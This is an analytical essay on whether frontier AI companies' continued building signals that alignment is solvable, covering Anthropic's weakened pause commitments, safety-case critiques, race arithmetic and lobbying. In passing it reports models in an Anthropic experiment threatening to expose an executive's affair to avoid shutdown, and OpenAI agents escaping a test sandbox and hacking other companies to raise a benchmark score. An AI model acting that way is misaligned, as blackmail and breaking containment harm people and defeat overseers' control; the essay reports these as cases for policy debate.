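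The conclusion applies to models from the summer of 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended it to future models within a specified scope. Outside that scope, one of the two general reasons gets weaker as models become more capable. A model that can't sabotage anything without getting caught is safe whatever its goals are, but once it can, its safety depends on whether researchers are right about its goals. The report is therefore compatible with Dario Amodei's 25 percent figure, which is about where AI is heading. Someone who sees only the headline could easily think Anthropic had examined the danger its chief executive talks about and found it very low.

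The evidence may also become harder to trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that once AI can automate AI research, it may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and says assessors should consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence.

Outside review helps, but it has limits. METR's reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and they acknowledged that their methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic has continued the practice. METR (2026) reviewed its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent a revised version during the review. METR has also run a pilot assessment of several companies, and they had no right to veto what it published about the industry. But as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says, the pilot wasn't designed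 to provide robust accountability.

### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

Safety cases, the structured arguments that Google DeepMind wants developers to make, come from industries that the public already somewhat trusts. British nuclear regulation formally introduced them in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accuse AI researchers of borrowing the name while leaving out much of the method.

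In those industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable, and change the design to reduce it. AI developers mostly begin theirs with a finished model, and argue that it is safe to release because they have looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. An argument made at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the company was going to do anyway.

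The critics are specialists in conventional safety engineering, so it isn't surprising that they want AI developers to use more of it. They also concede that the AI researchers' testing is rigorous. But their criticism matters for public reassurance because researchers justify safety cases partly by pointing to their success in nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails if AI developers don't do what made safety cases successful in those industries.

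AI developers could adopt some of the missing steps now, such as changing training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. It is less clear how they would design out a dangerous goal, since no one can set a model's goals by adjusting its internal numbers. An aircraft engineer who found a dangerous fault would usually know which part to change. Bowman and colleagues were careful to call their document a "risk report" because they weren't claiming to have met a particular standard of safety.

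### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to stop can reassure even people who have no faith in the tests, because it suggests that the company will notice if the problem turns out to be too hard, and will then stop. Such a promise commits the company to holding back any model that reaches a stated level of danger unless certain safeguards are in place.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level matched dangerous abilities with the precautions they required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those precautions. The policy dealt with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

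The policy set out how a pause would happen. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power, a measure that includes better training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it expected real danger, so that a model couldn't pass the danger threshold between tests. If a test gave a warning before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the danger was close, it would not resume training until the precautions were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock it away and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

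Anthropic also described the policy to the British government. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and calls the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, also understood the policy as a promise to pause. If Anthropic believed its tools had outrun its ability to control them, she said, "they would stop building them", according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

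The 2023 document was franker than that summary. Anthropic admitted that it had defined precautions only for the next level, and compared the exercise to building an aeroplane in flight. It said it was generally impossible at the time to produce positive evidence that a model was safe. It also reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval, and to loosen it substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe.

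Anthropic revised the policy several times before it gave up the central promise.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its precautions fall behind |
| October 2024 | It replaces preset tests with a case-by-case argument that a model is far enough from danger, and drops the sixfold margin |
| March 2025 | It no longer promises to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
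| May 2025 | It excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its current security standard must withstand |
| February 2026 | It drops the unilateral promise to pause |

In May 2025, Anthropic still presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if it paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

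The version in force since July 2026 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving AI that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing.

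That leaves out the case people worry about most, a close race between companies that can't show their systems are safe. Anthropic has promised that if it thinks the industry's systems pose a high risk and it continues partly because rivals would anyway, it will publish its reasoning and what it did to alert the public. It must also get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its mission.

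Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic continued building, either its precautions had kept up or it had broken its word. Since the change, it could continue while believing the risk is high. Anyone who has read both versions should therefore find its continued building less reassuring, but people who know only that Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy won't notice the change, because the name is the same.

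OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said that their safety commitments might depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether others did. Anthropic's original promise had been firmer, so weakening it was a bigger change.

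### Was it a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial interest in the company's success.

Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to lead to a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks they partly succeeded. For example, Anthropic made its models considerably harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons because its policy gave many busy departments a common goal.

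His main argument against the old promise is that a large "grey zone" lies between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its latest model posed little risk of helping people make such weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused at the start of that period would look deluded and its competitors would benefit.

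He also says the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If staff declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop. He felt enormous pressure to find that models hadn't crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says this incentive could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

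This is a good argument for separating the assessment of danger from its consequences. But the argument also weakens the reassurance the old policy offered, since a company is most tempted to decide it has passed its own tests when failing them would be expensive. Under the new policy, Anthropic has less reason to understate the dangers it finds, but it won't necessarily stop development if they are serious.

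A reply, apparently by Aysja Johnson, calls the revision "the breaking of a meaningful promise". Johnson argues that readers expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the condition that would make it stop, which many considered the point of the policy. Anthropic's employees had defended the policy on that basis, and people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change drastically. He thought the claim that people had relied on the promise was probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen.

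Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He also cites an exchange in which Evan Hubinger told a critic that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replies that the policy did state this, and that he was describing its text, not promising that it would never change. Habryka compares this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

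Karnofsky says Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but the first version, from 2023, supports the critics on this important point. It mentioned only an extreme emergency, and a footnote said that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Anthropic added a broader exception for reckless rivals in the 2024 revision. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily get the impression of a unilateral commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

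Habryka's most useful example is about computer security. The old policy implied that Anthropic would be able to protect its models from theft by hostile states before they reached a certain level of power. Habryka, who has an amateur background in computer security, thought this was unachievable. When he warned that China would steal any powerful model, some people answered that he must be wrong, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. They took the promise as evidence that the problem was solvable. Karnofsky now says he sees no plausible way to reach that level of security within about two years, short of pausing or something nearly as drastic.

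This is one critic's recollection of private conversations, and it concerns theft, not alignment. Still, it fits the charge of tractability washing unusually well, because informed people drew the inference and a senior figure at the company later confirmed that it was wrong. Others were never reassured. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that if he had ever believed in the policy at all, he would "probably feel pretty betrayed right now". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and a reader asked in the comments where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

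To his credit, Karnofsky also wrote openly that he doesn't believe such a policy will lead any frontier developer to unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. If he is right, nobody should have taken much comfort from these promises, including those still in force at other companies. He thinks the revision may lead regulators to conclude that they "can't leave this up to the companies", and he agrees. One reader wished this point had come earlier than two-thirds of the way through the post.

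### Did the promises hold off stricter rules?

According to the align-washing argument, visible safety efforts will make lawmakers go easier on companies. In 2023, supporters of promises to stop predicted the opposite. Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action wasn't enough and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, but he expected company policies to make regulation easier. Hubinger agreed, and complained that critics kept calling the policies insufficient, which he had never denied.

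What followed gives each side some support. Karnofsky says a requirement to have such a policy is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing. So the companies' own practices did give lawmakers something to copy. But he doesn't think any government has come close to requiring companies to pause under stated conditions.

Habryka concludes that the effort was a huge waste, and that people worried about AI should have pressed directly for measures that slow it down, such as legal liability or limits on data centres. Karnofsky answers that he has seen even less appetite for such measures. Neither man's impression of the political mood can settle the disagreement, which depends on what lawmakers would have done if the companies had promised nothing.

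### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could increase the danger even if they work and nobody exaggerates them. They present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but most people will find its conclusion implausible.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

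1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

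It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to measures like sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't grow more dangerous over time.

The third premise is more plausible than it may look. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its aim for more dangerous models was "to safely enable their use", not to prohibit them. Public reassurance would itself add to the danger if, as Cappelen and colleagues argue, AI that seems safe will attract more money and so speed up the development of dangerous systems.

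The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose that without safety measures, AI is certain to fail early and do some amount of harm. With them, it fails with probability *p*, but the failure comes later and does *k* times as much harm. The measures reduce expected harm only if *p* × *k* is less than 1. They would need to prevent the later failure more than half the time if it would be twice as bad, and more than 99.9 percent of the time if it would be a thousand times as bad.

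Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could ever become so reliable, because every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people and equipment. Safety is also harder to achieve than destruction because it requires precision. If AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect may grow along with its power to harm, but even a brief period in which the power to harm is greater could be disastrous.

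These are reasons to be pessimistic about perfect safety, but they don't show that failure is certain. The comparison also changes if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be. If an early failure would already kill everyone, *k* is about 1 and any reduction in the chance of failure is worth having. Cappelen and colleagues accept that, if nothing is worse than death, the argument stops working once the climber is high enough for any fall to kill her, but they suggest that AI could do worse things than kill us. The argument is therefore strongest against measures that help companies get from today's fairly weak systems to lethal ones.

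The argument also counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, the first successful attack will be bigger, but you should still save it. They reply that the later attacks may not be certain, and that the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. But then the early disaster helps only by leading people to adopt safety measures. An early AI accident would likewise have to make people stop or become much more careful. If they fixed the fault and carried on, they would suffer the small disaster and then the large one.

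The climbing analogy also lumps together different kinds of safety work. A method that makes a risky product good enough to sell may well be chalk. An experiment that reveals a hidden danger gives the climber a reason to come down, and a pause keeps her where she is. A promise to pause is like a pause only if the company keeps it. If the promise brings the company trust and money but lapses when the company would have to pause, it has worked more like chalk.

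### Research meant to frighten

Companies' safety research doesn't always reassure people. In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models in a fictional company, where they learned from emails that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. The models often threatened to reveal the affair. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment (quoted in Willison, 2026).

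This counts against the charge, at least as a description of everything the companies do. A company that wanted only to reassure lawmakers wouldn't use its own product in an experiment designed to disturb them. A scenario built for effect is easy to dismiss as a stunt, and anyone who already thinks that talk of danger is marketing will find the team member's remark suspicious, but the models' behaviour in the fictional company was real.

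Policymakers learned from the exercise that models can misbehave, but not whether anyone can solve the problem. Frightening research can even make a company look more capable. Anthropic reported alarming behaviour in 2025, and by the end of the year Leike reported a near-complete fix for one kind of it. Both reports were useful, but someone who hears about a danger and then a fix may expect the next danger to be fixed too. The company could correct that expectation by saying, whenever it announces a fix, whether it has any reason to think the fix would work on a system too capable for people to check.

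## Why the companies say they carry on, and whether the reasons remove the reassurance

Most of the companies that warn of catastrophe have explained why they keep building. Some of these explanations, if true, mean that continued building is no evidence that the danger is manageable. So a company could in principle cancel the reassurance its conduct gives by offering such an explanation, provided that people hear it.

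### The reasons

The reason people at the companies give most readily is that somebody else would build it anyway. In June 2025, Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that it was happening with or without him: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant." The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also quotes him as saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he'd at least like to be alive to see it. He was clearly not promising that the problem is under control.

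Amodei makes a more ambitious argument. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds that a company run as Anthropic intends to be could make AI less dangerous overall than if the company didn't exist. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy and its good practices attract staff whom its rivals also want. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this.

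He also argues that safety researchers need capable models to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason to have built today's models but a weaker one for building next year's, since by that account researchers could keep learning from the current ones for a long time. Amodei partly accepts this, and now wants to slow down to give researchers time to do so.

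Another reason companies give is influence. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic has argued for years that a leading AI company gets included in policy discussions in Washington, where it can press for rules adequate to catastrophic risks.

The potential benefits are another reason to carry on. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes this might accept a large risk without believing it can be made safe, as a patient might accept a dangerous operation. Unlike the patient, they would also be exposing everyone else to the risk.

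All of these people would presumably regard human extinction as a terrible outcome, but a few prominent figures in AI have seemed less sure. The supplement cites Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who asked whether it would be so bad if AI took over and killed us all. They aren't typical, but anyone who assumes that developers would stop if they expected a catastrophe also assumes that developers would consider it bad.

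### Thirty percent or twenty-five

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careful company stops building AI and 25 percent if it continues. Continuing would cut the risk by a sixth, which is a good reason to continue if the company cares about people's survival. But it would still be helping to build something with a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

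The company would make the same choice if the figures were 95 and 90 percent, or 6 and 1 percent. Its choice depends on the difference between the two risks, but the public wants to know how low the risk could go. If a company stays for this reason, its staying is not evidence that the problem is tractable. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule suggested the same for a world of strong competition.

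The 5 points have to come from somewhere. Say the careful company has a one-in-four chance of being the first to build superintelligence. The risk is 10 percent if it gets there first and 30 percent if a rival does. The total risk is then

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 2.5% + 22.5% = 25%

The company earns its 5 points only if it is three times as safe as its rivals and has a real chance of beating them.

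Critics reply that by joining the race the company pushes its rivals to move faster. If they cut corners to keep up, and the risk from them rises from 30 to 37 percent, the total becomes 2.5 + 27.75, or just over 30 percent. That seven-point rise is enough that the company would have done better to stop. If rivals instead copy its safety practices, as Amodei hopes, and the risk from them falls to 26 percent, the total drops to 22 percent.

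Amodei admits that both effects exist. He writes that a company in the lead can pull the others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, despite many mistakes. But he gives no figure for either effect, so outsiders have to take the 5 points, or whatever the true number is, on trust. Collman, Rogero and Brewer complained that this estimate was missing.

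Every company can also reason this way about itself. Five companies may each believe they are the careful one, but they can't all be safer than the average of the other four. Even if each is right that quitting alone would leave the world slightly worse off, the world might be much better off if all five quit together. The supplement describes the same trap for an individual engineer at OpenAI, who may think that OpenAI would probably destroy the world without them, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down.

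According to the supplement, this doesn't explain most of what happens at the companies. It puts more weight on wishful thinking and on a culture that has grown used to enormous risks. It also points out that researchers who now say China would otherwise get there first did not give that reason when OpenAI began. The reason could still be sound, but if it isn't why they started, they might not stop if it no longer applied.

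According to the supplement, structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years. No engineer would defend a bridge with a 25 percent chance of collapse by saying that a competitor's would have a 30 percent chance. Amodei could answer that people stay safely on the bank if an engineer turns down the job, whereas if his company stopped building AI, they would be exposed to a competitor's AI instead. That answer is reasonable if he is right about the competitor, but it gives the public no reason to think that either company's AI is safe.

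### Which message is louder

If the companies stated this argument prominently and in full, much of the reassurance would disappear. A frank company might say, "We think there is a one-in-four chance of catastrophe if we stay in the race, and a slightly higher chance if we leave." Musk comes closest in tone. Amodei makes the comparison in his November essay but leaves out the level of risk. He writes instead that people can never reduce the risks to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small".

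News coverage focused on the hopeful half. In Axios, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quoted the line about very small risks and said Amodei was presenting Anthropic as a torchbearer of responsible development. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, says he thinks the essay implies that slowing down within the United States would probably be enough to make the risks very small, though he concedes that Amodei doesn't explicitly say so. Lifland himself thinks it would take many years of slowdown, and so probably a deal with China.

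In the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He then adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That remark may reassure people more than anything else in the essay.

This is the assumption that makes continued building reassuring. People who read the remark have been told that Anthropic would stop if it thought the problem was hopeless, so they can reasonably take its continued building as evidence that it sees some hope. But under the 30-versus-25 argument, the company should stay even if it thought the problem was hopeless, as long as its rivals were worse. The remark also fits poorly with Anthropic's current safety policy, which no longer includes a general promise to pause.

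The policy and the remark don't strictly contradict each other. It may be possible to build AI safely and still likely that companies in a hurry will fail to. But then "it is possible" is a very weak claim, which even MIRI accepts in principle for superintelligence. A reader who hears "we believe it is possible, or we would stop" will probably find it more reassuring than such a weak claim justifies.

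### Asking everyone to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that warned of AI improving faster than people could control it. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

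The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that the world was in "a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. These are unusually clear public statements, by people in a position to know, that the companies' pace does not reflect their confidence. Anyone who has read them has less reason to be reassured that the companies carry on.

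Signing required little of the companies. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but it doesn't commit any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be for use if slowing down ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a company statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

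Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had already said in June that it would favour a pause, on condition that several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". The condition doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere, because a company that sincerely feared its rivals would insist on it, and so would one that wanted to sound cautious and expected nobody to agree.

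By September Amodei was no longer speaking of some future need. He wrote that companies had to start making their models more capable at a slower rate. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

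1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two depend on other people.

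In response, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right," according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*. Hassabis also backed the call. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had set aside years of feuding to endorse a slower pace.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of essays by technology executives, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown. The leader loses least from a slowdown that binds everyone, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. The request could still be sincere, because a company that stays in the race only because its rivals would be worse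 ought to want an agreement that restrains them all. To judge whether the companies mean it, one has to look at what they have done without waiting for an agreement.

### What anyone has actually delayed

Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused in response to an accident rather than as a precaution, but the pause shows that a leading company can stop training for a time.

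Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main aims were to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, against theft and to improve its alignment. The delay was a precaution, and no security incident had prompted it. The start moved from November to January, and Anthropic will postpone it again if it isn't satisfied by then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

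He also proposed a waiting period, to stop AI from improving itself too fast for people to follow. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build better ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will experiment with this on its own, but with a wait of 14 days.

Two groups of researchers have estimated what these measures would achieve, both using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. Their estimates broadly agree, but because they rely on the same model, neither independently confirms the other.

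| Measure | Lifland's median estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities | None given |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months for automated AI research; 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

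The delays are modest because research doesn't stop. As Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, staff keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Postponing training for six weeks also slows the company's progress only a little in the long run, because its other research continues.

In September Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if people spent the time on alignment. Gould and Bostock estimate that the wait Anthropic has adopted would provide about a tenth of a year, and a 60-day wait about a third of a year. Both essays propose further remedies, and Amodei's include wider limits on the pace of progress. But the existing measures would provide far less than the year or two he described.

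Olle Häggström, another critic, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to about 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Lifland is less critical of the wait, which he calls non-negligible and considers useful practice, although he wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

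The six-week delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, so it should be judged by whether those improve, not only by how many days it adds before superintelligence. Outsiders will learn something in January from whether Anthropic decides it is ready. The company also probably gave something up by delaying, which makes the delay better evidence of real concern than any essay or letter. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem to have announced nothing similar.

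None of this is evidence that the problem is tractable, though. A company that makes a sacrifice shows that it believes in the danger, but it may not know how to remove it. The 14-day wait may even be evidence against tractability. Amodei recommends a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, and BNN Bloomberg attributes the difference to investors and the race. So Anthropic is moving faster than its own chief executive thinks the industry should, and the public should take its speed mainly as a sign of competition.

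### What the companies asked lawmakers for

The claim that a leading company can win better rules is easier to check than the claim that it lowers the overall risk, because companies leave a record when they lobby.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. That July, Anthropic wrote to legislators asking them to reduce the state's powers to enforce standards before harm occurred and to rely more on liability afterwards. Legislators amended the bill, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill in a letter the same day, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Musk said a few days later that California should probably pass it. Newsom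 vetoed it in September.

In *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of companies' broken promises and inconsistencies, the campaign group ControlAI accuses Anthropic of lobbying in California against testing and auditing and in favour of imposing fines only after a catastrophe. That describes the July letter fairly, if harshly, but not Anthropic's final position. ControlAI accuses OpenAI of claiming to want regulation while lobbying the European Union for less.

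Anthropic gave firmer support to laws that mainly require companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company also helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. He concedes that measures like these "are not enough" but says they felt like all that was possible. Greenblatt wanted him to distinguish in this way between what would be adequate and what politicians would accept, although Amodei did so after the event. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European ones.

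The companies also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. OpenAI and Google asked for pre-emption in their March 2025 submissions on the White House's AI plan. That June, Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate soon rejected by 99 votes to 1.

Political spending followed a similar pattern. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political committees with tens of millions of dollars. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First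 Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Someone can sincerely fear AI and still prefer one national law to fifty state ones. A company that holds this view should support a strong national law, and even Anthropic has had trouble on this point.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, and developers could pay them as long as the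 payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Hashim called Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded company, was on the defensive.

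The word "imminent" matters most for the question of tractability. Under the draft, a model in Karnofsky's grey zone, which nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous, would have gone on sale. Allowing this is sensible if engineers can expect to fix the problem as they go along. But if the problem might be intractable, and the worst failures might give little warning, the developer should have to show that the model is safe.

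Anthropic defended the draft by saying it only turned proposals the company had been making openly since June into legislative text. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said congressional offices had wanted to know what those proposals would look like as a bill. He added that the draft left out some measures Anthropic would eventually like to see, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), replied that lawmakers treat a company's draft as what the company is asking for, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for compromise.

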